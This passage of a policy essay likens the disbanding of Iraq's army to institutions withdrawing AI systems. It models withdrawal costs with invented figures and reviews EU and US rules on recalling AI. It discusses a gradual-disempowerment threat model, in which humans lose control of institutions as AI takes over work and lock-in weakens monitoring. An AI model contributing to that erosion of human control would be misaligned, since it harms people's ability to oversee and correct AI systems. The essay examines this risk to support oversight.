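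Most of those dismissed were to get one month's pay. People already drawing a military pension would keep it. The authority presumed that every officer ranked colonel or above was a senior Baathist, and he would get nothing unless he could prove otherwise.

Bremer did consider what Iraqis would lose. He temporarily kept the interior ministry because it ran the police, the customs service and, "incredibly, the sewer system". He kept the ministry responsible for universities because the authority was trying to reopen them. The memo also warned that cutting off all military pensioners could lead to serious discontent, more terrorism and much more crime.

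But the authority had no force ready to do the army's work. Order 2 promised a New Iraqi Corps "in the near future", and the memo said places would be limited, especially for officers. The one-off payments would also be late, because the authority had no list of the people it was dismissing. According to its official list of orders, the authority established a civil defence force and a service to guard public buildings in early September, more than three months after it dissolved the army.

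### What the orders did

Former soldiers protested in Baghdad within weeks, and on 18 June American troops shot two of them dead. Five days later the authority announced monthly payments, which it had not planned in May, to as many as 250,000 former soldiers. By then attacks on American forces were becoming frequent.

Former officers played an important part in the violence that followed. The best-known is Samir al-Khlifawi, a former colonel in Hussein's air defence forces who later planned Islamic State's expansion into Syria. The orders had taken away the income and rank of thousands of men who knew how to organise fighters and had access to weapons.

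That makes it very likely that the orders strengthened the insurgency, but nobody can say by how much. Some officers would have fought a foreign occupation even on full pay. American troops had killed protesters in Falluja in late April, before either order, and the occupation had too few soldiers to stop looting or guard the arms depots. Historians cannot observe what would have happened if Iraq had kept its army. The careers of men like al-Khlifawi show only that some dismissed officers became insurgents; many others went home and stayed there.

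Bremer and his defence adviser, Walter Slocombe, have long argued that the army had already broken up by itself, and they reject the charge that they broke up a working one. The conscripts, most of them Shia Muslims, had deserted and gone home, and looters had stripped the barracks. To bring the soldiers back, the Americans would have had to recall the mostly Sunni officers who had commanded them, and Shia and Kurdish leaders remembered what that army had done to their people.

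Bremer and Slocombe were right that the Iraqi army had no organised units left in April 2003. Their critics reply that soldiers who have gone home can be called back. American planners had intended before the war to keep much of the regular army, and some American officers in Baghdad were already in touch with Iraqi commanders who had registered tens of thousands of men.

Both sides accept most of the facts but dispute whether a scattered army still counted as a fallback. It had some value as one, because the men still had their training, knew their commanders and wanted to be paid. Recalling them would have been slow, and dangerous if the wrong officers returned with them. Order 2 cancelled their ranks and left them to apply for a limited number of places in a different force. The authority could have formally dissolved the units and paid the men from the start, roughly as it did later,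 after the protests.

### Maduro's capture

American forces removed another ruler in January 2026 but left his government in place. On 3 January they bombed military sites around Caracas, seized Nicolás Maduro and his wife, and flew them to New York to face drug charges. The raid took a few hours. Venezuelan officials said about 100 people died, and Cuba said 32 of its military and intelligence personnel had died.

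Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over and was sworn in on 5 January. Venezuela's supreme court did not declare the presidency permanently vacant, a declaration that would have required an election within 30 days. In the first weeks the interior and defence ministers kept their posts, and her brother Jorge continued to lead the legislature. The opposition had strong evidence that it had won the 2024 presidential election, but it received no share of power, and Trump chose to deal with Rodríguez instead.

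Foreign soldiers removed both Hussein and Maduro, so foreign intervention alone does not explain the collapse of public order in Iraq. A week after Maduro's removal, Venezuela's police and army were still taking orders from the same people. It also mattered that Iraq had been through a full invasion and that its state had begun to fall apart before Bremer arrived, whereas the United States did not try to occupy Venezuela.

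That stability meant many Venezuelans had to keep living under the officials who had kept Maduro in power. Under the recall rules in 2016, his appointed vice-president would have finished his term if voters had removed him late enough in it. Ten years later, American forces removed him without a vote, with much the same result.

### The ruler and the apparatus

Removing a ruler and dismantling the institutions he ruled through are separate acts, and they can have very different consequences. Zimbabwe's generals removed Mugabe and kept his ministries, party and army. American forces did the same with Maduro. In Iraq, the invasion removed Hussein, and the occupiers then used the two orders to remove many of the people who had kept the country running. If the occupiers had stopped after 9 April, they would still have faced looting and an armed resistance, but with more people to help them deal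 with both.

An institution that withdraws an AI system may be doing either of these things. In February 2026 Hegseth could bar Anthropic from defence work with a single post, because that decision concerned only who the supplier would be. But analysts also relied on Claude in their daily work. If the Pentagon had switched Claude off everywhere that evening and promised a replacement soon, it would have come much closer to Order 2. Instead, the Pentagon kept Claude running for months, and the Post Office has kept Horizon for years, because their staff depended on these systems.

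In his memo, Bremer went through the ministries one by one, asked what else each of them did, and spared the one he found was running the sewers. Any institution could copy this step. He seems to have asked the question less carefully about the army, perhaps because he thought of it mainly as an instrument of Hussein's rule. But the army also employed several hundred thousand men and was the only large body of trained Iraqis who might have guarded a depot. Managers can make a similar mistake with software when they list what a system was bought to do and overlook the jobs that staff have since found for it.

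The comparison does not hold for violence. Dismissed soldiers have families to feed, grievances and often guns. Claude had none of these, and the officials who missed it took their complaints to reporters. More than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died violently between the invasion and the departure of American troops in 2011, and even the small coup in Harare killed at least one person. Nobody has died in a fight over the withdrawal of an AI model. A badly planned withdrawal could still cause deaths through a missed diagnosis in a hospital or a misread image on a battlefield, but the institution could stop such errors by turning the system back on.

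An institution that regrets withdrawing an AI model can usually restore it, because the model does not change while it is stored, provided that the owner still offers it and the software around it still exists. By the autumn of 2003, Bremer could not have reassembled Iraq's old army by repealing his order to disband it, because its former soldiers had sold their equipment, found other work, left the country or joined the insurgents.

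The reasons for acting were different too. Hussein's security services had tortured and murdered people for decades, and many Iraqis would have seen keeping those services as a betrayal. Some of the organizations that Bremer dissolved deserved it, regardless of the disruption. An institution rarely has so strong a reason to withdraw an AI system before it has a replacement, although subpostmasters imprisoned on evidence from the Post Office's faulty Horizon software might think that withdrawing it was just as urgent.

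## Whether growing dependence makes AI systems harder to withdraw

An institution that finds a serious fault in an AI system has to weigh the harm of keeping it against the disruption of withdrawing it. That disruption grows as staff rely on the system for more of their work and lose the skill to manage without it, though it may shrink as AI gets better at moving work from one system to another.

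### What a withdrawal costs

A simple formula covers most of the costs that institutions faced in the earlier cases:

K = S + d × t + R

The total cost of withdrawing an AI system is K = S + dt + R. S is the one-off cost of rebuilding whatever people had attached to the system. The institution loses an amount d each day for the t days until it has an equally good substitute. R is the cost of overcoming opposition, such as legal fees, compensation and concessions to the supplier. Withdrawal is worthwhile if the harm it avoids is greater than K.

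Suppose an imaginary benefits office uses an AI system to process claims. All the figures are invented. Rebuilding the office's other software would cost $20 million. Each day without the system or an equal substitute would cost $0.5 million in overtime and late payments. Nobody opposes the withdrawal, so R is zero. The system's errors do $0.2 million of harm a day, or $73 million a year.

Without a fallback, the office needs 200 days to find an equally good substitute, so K is 20 + 0.5 × 200, or $120 million. With a tested fallback that is working properly within 10 days, K is 20 + 0.5 × 10, or $25 million. Switching the system off would avoid $73 million of harm in the first year, so an immediate shutdown is worth its cost only if the office has the fallback, even though the system and its errors are the same in both cases.

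The office could also keep the system running while it prepares a replacement. Over 200 days, the system's errors would do $40 million of harm, and rebuilding would bring the total to $60 million.

| What the office does | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|
| Keeps the system | $73 million |
| Switches it off at once, with no fallback | $120 million |
| Switches it off at once, with a tested fallback | $25 million |
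| Keeps it for 200 days while preparing a replacement | $60 million |

Without a fallback, gradual replacement is the cheapest choice here because the system does less harm in a day than its absence would. If its errors did more than $0.5 million of harm a day, the office should switch it off at once, even with nothing ready to take over. The Pentagon and the Post Office both chose gradual replacement. The risk is that the replacement may arrive years late, as the Post Office's did.

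An office that plans one year at a time may also keep a system too long. Suppose it has no fallback and isn't preparing a replacement. Keeping the system causes $73 million of harm a year, and switching it off costs $120 million. If the office compares only these two figures every January, it will never withdraw the system, even though two years of harm, at $146 million, exceed the cost of withdrawal.

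In the same example, an office with no fallback that had to choose between shutting the system down immediately and keeping it would keep it and accept $73 million of harm, so having the fallback saves the office $48 million. If a court or a minister forces the office to shut the system down at once, the fallback saves $95 million. The office has to pay for the fallback before it knows whether it will need it, and the fallback is an easy item to cut from a budget.

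In practice, people adapt, so the daily loss normally shrinks. If it fell steadily from $0.5 million to nothing over the 200 days, the office would lose $50 million instead of $100 million, and K would be $70 million, just low enough to justify an immediate shutdown. Because claimants suffer from the errors while the office pays for the withdrawal, the office may also keep a system it would drop if it had to bear both. R is hard to estimate in advance, although Sourbut suspected that opposition would matter more than the disruption itself.

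### Why the cost may rise

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could gradually lose control of their economies and governments without any AI system seizing power. They say companies and states serve people's interests partly because they need people's work, and that this need shrinks as AI does more of the work. A company that insists on close human oversight may be slower and more expensive than rivals that insist on less, and those rivals eventually replace it.

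Competition of this kind would raise the daily loss, d. A bank that gives up an AI system works more slowly and also loses customers to banks that kept theirs, so its loss depends on what the other banks do. If a regulator made all the banks stop on the same day, none would lose customers to another. Each bank might therefore welcome an order to withdraw a system that it would never withdraw alone.

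Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes a similar trap for individuals. Each person may sensibly hand work to AI and use experience to adjust how much they check it. If everyone does this without shared rules, standards of knowledge can fall to a level nobody would have chosen. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but all would do better by cooperating. Professional standards can change the outcome by committing people to check their work. The result is theoretical, and Hila allows that such patterns can shift when conditions change.

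Dependence can also lengthen t, the time an institution needs to find a good substitute. The doctors in the Polish and Norwegian studies had learned their work before the AI arrived, but Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning some skills before AI takes them over. A student who thinks AI will soon read medical scans has less reason to train as a radiologist, and a hospital has less reason to pay for the training. The supply of radiologists who could replace the system could then begin to shrink before the hospital has bought it.

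Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) add in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that experts usually begin by doing routine work. A company that gives this work to AI saves money now, but in ten years it may have too few experienced people to check what the AI does. They call this the "missing junior loop". It makes the AI harder to withdraw, and makes people less likely to notice a fault that should lead to its withdrawal.

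An AI system can also be hard to withdraw because its supplier is hard to replace. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines the chains of companies behind AI products, in which one company may provide the model, another the data and a third the application. Only a few companies can afford to build the largest models. A customer that changes supplier may have to retrain and retest its product, adapt core parts of it, rebuild its engineers' routines and teach its staff again. Suppliers often sell analytics and developer tools together with the model, so a customer that leaves has to replace those too. Hopkins and colleagues warn that some customers may have "no viable path forward" if a model fails.

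That warning was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Nguyen could list half a dozen alternatives to OpenAI in 2026, and the developers who lost Fable 5 that June were barely slowed. But Hopkins and colleagues were also concerned that banks, shops, hospitals and schools might all rely on the same few suppliers. One hospital can change supplier within a week, with difficulty, but if thousands of institutions had to leave the same supplier in the same week, the others might not have enough computing power or staff to serve them all.

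#### When the customer loses its hold on the supplier

A customer that cannot easily leave has less influence over its supplier. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model this mathematically with one supplier and one customer. The supplier decides how open its product is to inspection and how much to spend on making it safer. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the product. Monitoring is worthwhile only if the evidence it produces gives the customer some recourse, such as compensation or a believable threat to leave.

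In the model, the customer's recourse is δ/(1 + s), where s is the switching cost and δ is the share of its losses that a customer with no switching cost could recover. At s = 1 the customer has half as much recourse as it would if leaving were free, and at s = 9 it has a tenth. A customer with less recourse gains less from evidence, so it monitors less. Regulators then see fewer failures, and the supplier spends less on safety because it has less reason to fear a penalty.

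In their illustrative example, the chance of harm is 60 per cent if the supplier makes no effort. It is 37 per cent when the switching cost is 9 and 27 per cent when it is 1. The supplier meets the customer's documentation requirements at both switching costs, so a customer that only reads the documents would see no difference. Strong independent audits reduce the chance of harm to zero regardless of how locked in the customer is, because the auditor does not depend on the customer's monitoring.

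Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data. They also take the switching cost as given, so their model cannot show whether it grows as a system stays in use. But unlike the formula for K, the model shows that the harm may rise together with the cost of leaving. A locked-in customer has more reason to withdraw the system but may not find that out, because it is monitoring less. The Post Office was in roughly this position when it needed Fujitsu's records to learn whether Fujitsu's software had caused a shortfall.

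#### Opposition, and resistance to AI

The cost of overcoming opposition, R, could grow as more people earn their living from AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use money they make from AI to influence laws and public opinion, which would help them make more money. A government that got most of its tax revenue from AI companies would also lose money by acting against them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, imagines a political bloc of "AI-loyalists" made up of AI companies' owners and staff and the many businesses that depend on them. If overcoming opposition cost $50 million in the benefits office example, K would rise from $25 million to $75 million. Even with a tested fallback, withdrawal would then cost slightly more than the $73 million of harm it avoided in the first year.

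Jedlička introduces this bloc in an essay that mainly criticises Kulveit and colleagues. He objects that they describe only feedback that makes people more dependent, not feedback that works the other way. People who lose jobs or control over their lives tend to organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks opponents of AI may form a bloc of their own. He writes that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI but may grow, and that many of the affected workers are skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

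He is right that nobody should assume the public will be passive. A large movement against AI could make withdrawal politically easier, because a minister who switched off an unpopular system would gain support. But the machine-breakers did not stop the spread of machines, and the screenwriters asked for limits on AI, not its withdrawal. A movement can also do little about the number of trained staff. If an office has nobody left who can process claims by hand, public hostility may force it to switch the system off, but the claims will still be late.

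Competition puts more pressure on some institutions than others to keep an AI system. The pressure is strong among banks and software companies, and even stronger between armies. A land registry has no rivals, so it can give up a system without losing users. But an institution can become dependent on a system even without pressure from rivals. The Post Office had little competition for some of its services and still could not give up Horizon.

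### AI agents that do the moving

Much of the cost of changing software comes from tedious work. Somebody has to match the fields in the old database to those in the new one, copy the records, reconnect other programs, and test everything. Catalini and colleagues expect AI agents to take over this work. An agent could plan the move, test the connections, and run both systems side by side until the new one was stable. Since it is usually easy to check whether a record has moved or a payment has gone through, they think this part of the switching cost will fall towards zero.

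*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) makes a similar case for data, because agents can write the code that connects two systems even when one is old. *The Headless Firm* (2026) goes further and claims that firms can switch AI agent suppliers "instantly", because they have invested almost nothing in any particular agent.

If they are right, S will fall, and so will the part of t that institutions spend on technical work. But a substitute may also need approval. Suppose agents cut the benefits office's rebuilding cost from $20 million to $2 million and finish the technical work overnight, but the security review and legal approval still take 150 days. If the office has already switched off the old system and has no fallback, K is 2 + 0.5 × 150, or $77 million. That is far less than $120 million but still more than the harm from one year. The Pentagon also found that changing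 the model took minutes but approving it took months.

Catalini and colleagues accept part of this. They expect a system that has passed a regulator's checks to be very hard to displace in fields such as finance and health care, because a competitor has to pass them too. They also name two kinds of switching cost that agents cannot remove. One arises when customers cannot take information with them, such as a supplier's long record of past cases. The other arises when the people they deal with refuse to move. For example, a clinic may be ready to change its records system, but the laboratories and insurers that exchange data with it have to accept the new one.

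An institution also needs to trust that the move went well. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, finds that AI coding agents do well on clearly specified, self-contained tasks but struggle with old systems whose rules nobody wrote down, and with work where a small mistake can do great damage, such as financial calculations. Horizon is an old system of that kind, with services added over more than 20 years. The makers of AI coding tools also disclaim responsibility for the tools' output, so an institution that moves its accounts with an agent's help remains liable for the errors.

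Somebody therefore has to check the agent's work, and people check more slowly than agents write. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) expects checking to become the bottleneck in software production. She cites an experiment by Perry and others in which people who used an AI coding assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Today's agents are much better than that assistant, but they produce far more code for people to check. An institution can use a second AI to check the first, although Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may share blind spots.

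Klotz expects software companies to use AI too, by adding features that learn how each customer works, which would give the customer one more thing to lose by leaving.

AI will probably make it much easier to withdraw ordinary office software, where mistakes are easy to spot and no outsider has to approve the change. It will help less in hospitals, benefits offices and armies, where harmful faults matter most and where approval and trust take up more of the time. But these institutions can shorten approval, as the Pentagon did when it had to. An institution can also get a second system approved before it needs one, so that the 150 days pass while the first system is still working.

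### Replacing one model and giving up AI

An office that replaces one model with another still depends on AI. Klotz describes a company that stops buying finished software and has AI agents write its own. The company owns its code and no longer depends on the software supplier, but it needs an AI company's models to keep the code working. Klotz says it "trades application-level lock-in for infrastructure-level lock-in". He thinks this is usually a good trade, since several companies offer comparable models and the code can move between them.

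Schieferdecker is more worried about the same change. She argues that dependence shifts from the software to the means of producing it. An organisation that fits its tests, documents, working methods and staff training to one company's AI could own every line of its software and still be unable to change any of it without that company.

Klotz's reassurance holds if the organisation can switch between models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it harder for a supplier to cut customers off, though Klotz notes that they lag behind the best commercial models. But neither a rival supplier nor a downloaded model would help an organisation that had to manage without AI altogether.

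The formula for K can therefore give very different values for the same institution, depending on whether it loses one model or all of them. Suppose a hospital has three approved models and can move its work between them in a day. Withdrawing any one of them would cause almost no disruption. If the hospital had to give up all three, it might need a year to hire and train enough people. Easy replacement could even make losing all three harder, because managers who know that another model is always available have less reason to keep staff in practice.

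A government or an institution might have to withdraw several models at once if the models shared a fault. Hopkins and colleagues point out that companies tend to build on the same base models and training data, so a weakness in one product may exist in many others. The dispute over Fable 5 nearly raised this problem. Anthropic argued in its defence that rival models could find the same software flaws. If officials had believed this and still considered the ability too dangerous, they would have had to act against several companies at once, and GitHub and Notion could not have moved their customers to Opus 4.8.

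When all institutions have to stop using AI at the same time, each loses less to competitors, which lowers d. But they all need the same scarce people to take over the work, which lengthens t. A bank that gives up AI alone can hire retired staff who remember the old methods, whereas twenty banks doing so together would be bidding for the same few hundred people.

Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with this wider dependence. They do not claim that any particular model is hard to replace, so developers' easy switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 is not evidence against their argument. Better evidence would be what people can still do without any AI, which the Italian and colonoscopy studies cannot settle. On present evidence, individual models are becoming easier to withdraw, while AI as a whole is probably becoming harder to give up, though nobody has measured how much.

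### European rules on withdrawal and recall

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, uses "withdrawal" more narrowly than people usually do. Under the Act, withdrawing a system means keeping it from reaching new customers, while recalling it means getting it back from existing customers or disabling it for them. A hospital that relies on a system could therefore keep using it after a withdrawal but would lose it in a recall.

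Burnat and Davidson note that Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act allow the European Commission's AI Office to demand information about general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to evaluate them and to request measures. Under Article 93, the Office can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

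Under Article 79, if an AI system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules, national authorities can order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. The imaginary benefits office could meet that deadline with its ten-day fallback. Without that fallback, it would face more than six months of disruption, and the authority would know this when deciding whether to order a recall.

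The Act does not explicitly require such an authority to spare a system because people depend on it. But the phrase "necessary and appropriate" allows the Commission to consider the disruption, and EU law generally requires official measures to be proportionate. The Act also favours systems already in use. Most high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must eventually comply. Another article lets authorities permit the use of a high-risk system before it has passed its assessment, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life or key infrastructure.

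The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect only in August 2026, and it has apparently not yet requested a recall. The main duties for high-risk systems have been postponed until December 2027 or later, so national authorities have had little opportunity to enforce them. Burnat and Davidson would expect the power to evaluate models to be especially useful, because it gives regulators evidence that does not come from the supplier or a customer afraid of losing the system.

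### The American waiver

The US rule applies to the government's own use of AI. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, issued memo M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems, including testing before use, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency that cannot make a system meet these requirements must stop using it.

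An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a specific system. To do so, the officer must determine in writing that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or "would create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must also report the waiver to the budget office.

Under that test, an agency can strengthen its case for a waiver by letting its ability to work without AI decline. Suppose an agency uses AI to decide 50,000 claims a day, and the memo requires more human oversight than the agency provides. Ten years ago it had 2,000 people who could review claims, and now it has 40. If it follows the rule, most claims will wait for months, and the chief AI officer could reasonably call that an unacceptable impediment. An agency that had kept its reviewers could follow the rule without much delay and would have a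 weaker case for a waiver.

The wording does set a limit, because the officer has to show that following the practice would obstruct the agency's work, not just that switching the system off would. An agency can often test a system or open an appeals office while the system keeps running, and in those cases dependence is no excuse for not doing so. The argument is strongest where compliance would mean pausing the system or giving people work that the agency no longer has the staff to do. The Pentagon's test for keeping Claude was more openly about dependence, since the test was whether a "viable alternative" existed.

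Some waivers will be justified, because a late benefit payment can do more harm than an untested system, and a rule with no exceptions might force an agency to hurt the people the rule was meant to protect. But the officer who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants it, and may have originally approved the system.

No prominent case has emerged of an agency switching off a system because it failed to meet the memo's practices. Agencies retire software for many reasons, so a quiet withdrawal would be easy to miss. The memo excludes national security systems, so it did not cover Claude's work on the Pentagon's classified networks. The government used a presidential order and procurement law to withdraw Claude, and export controls to force Fable 5 off the market.

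To avoid rewarding neglect, an agency could grant a waiver for a fixed period, on condition that the recipient builds and tests a fallback before the period ends. The benefits office in the example would then keep the system for perhaps another 200 days, causing a further $40 million in harm. After that, it could switch the system off at a cost of $25 million and would have no grounds for requesting the same waiver again.
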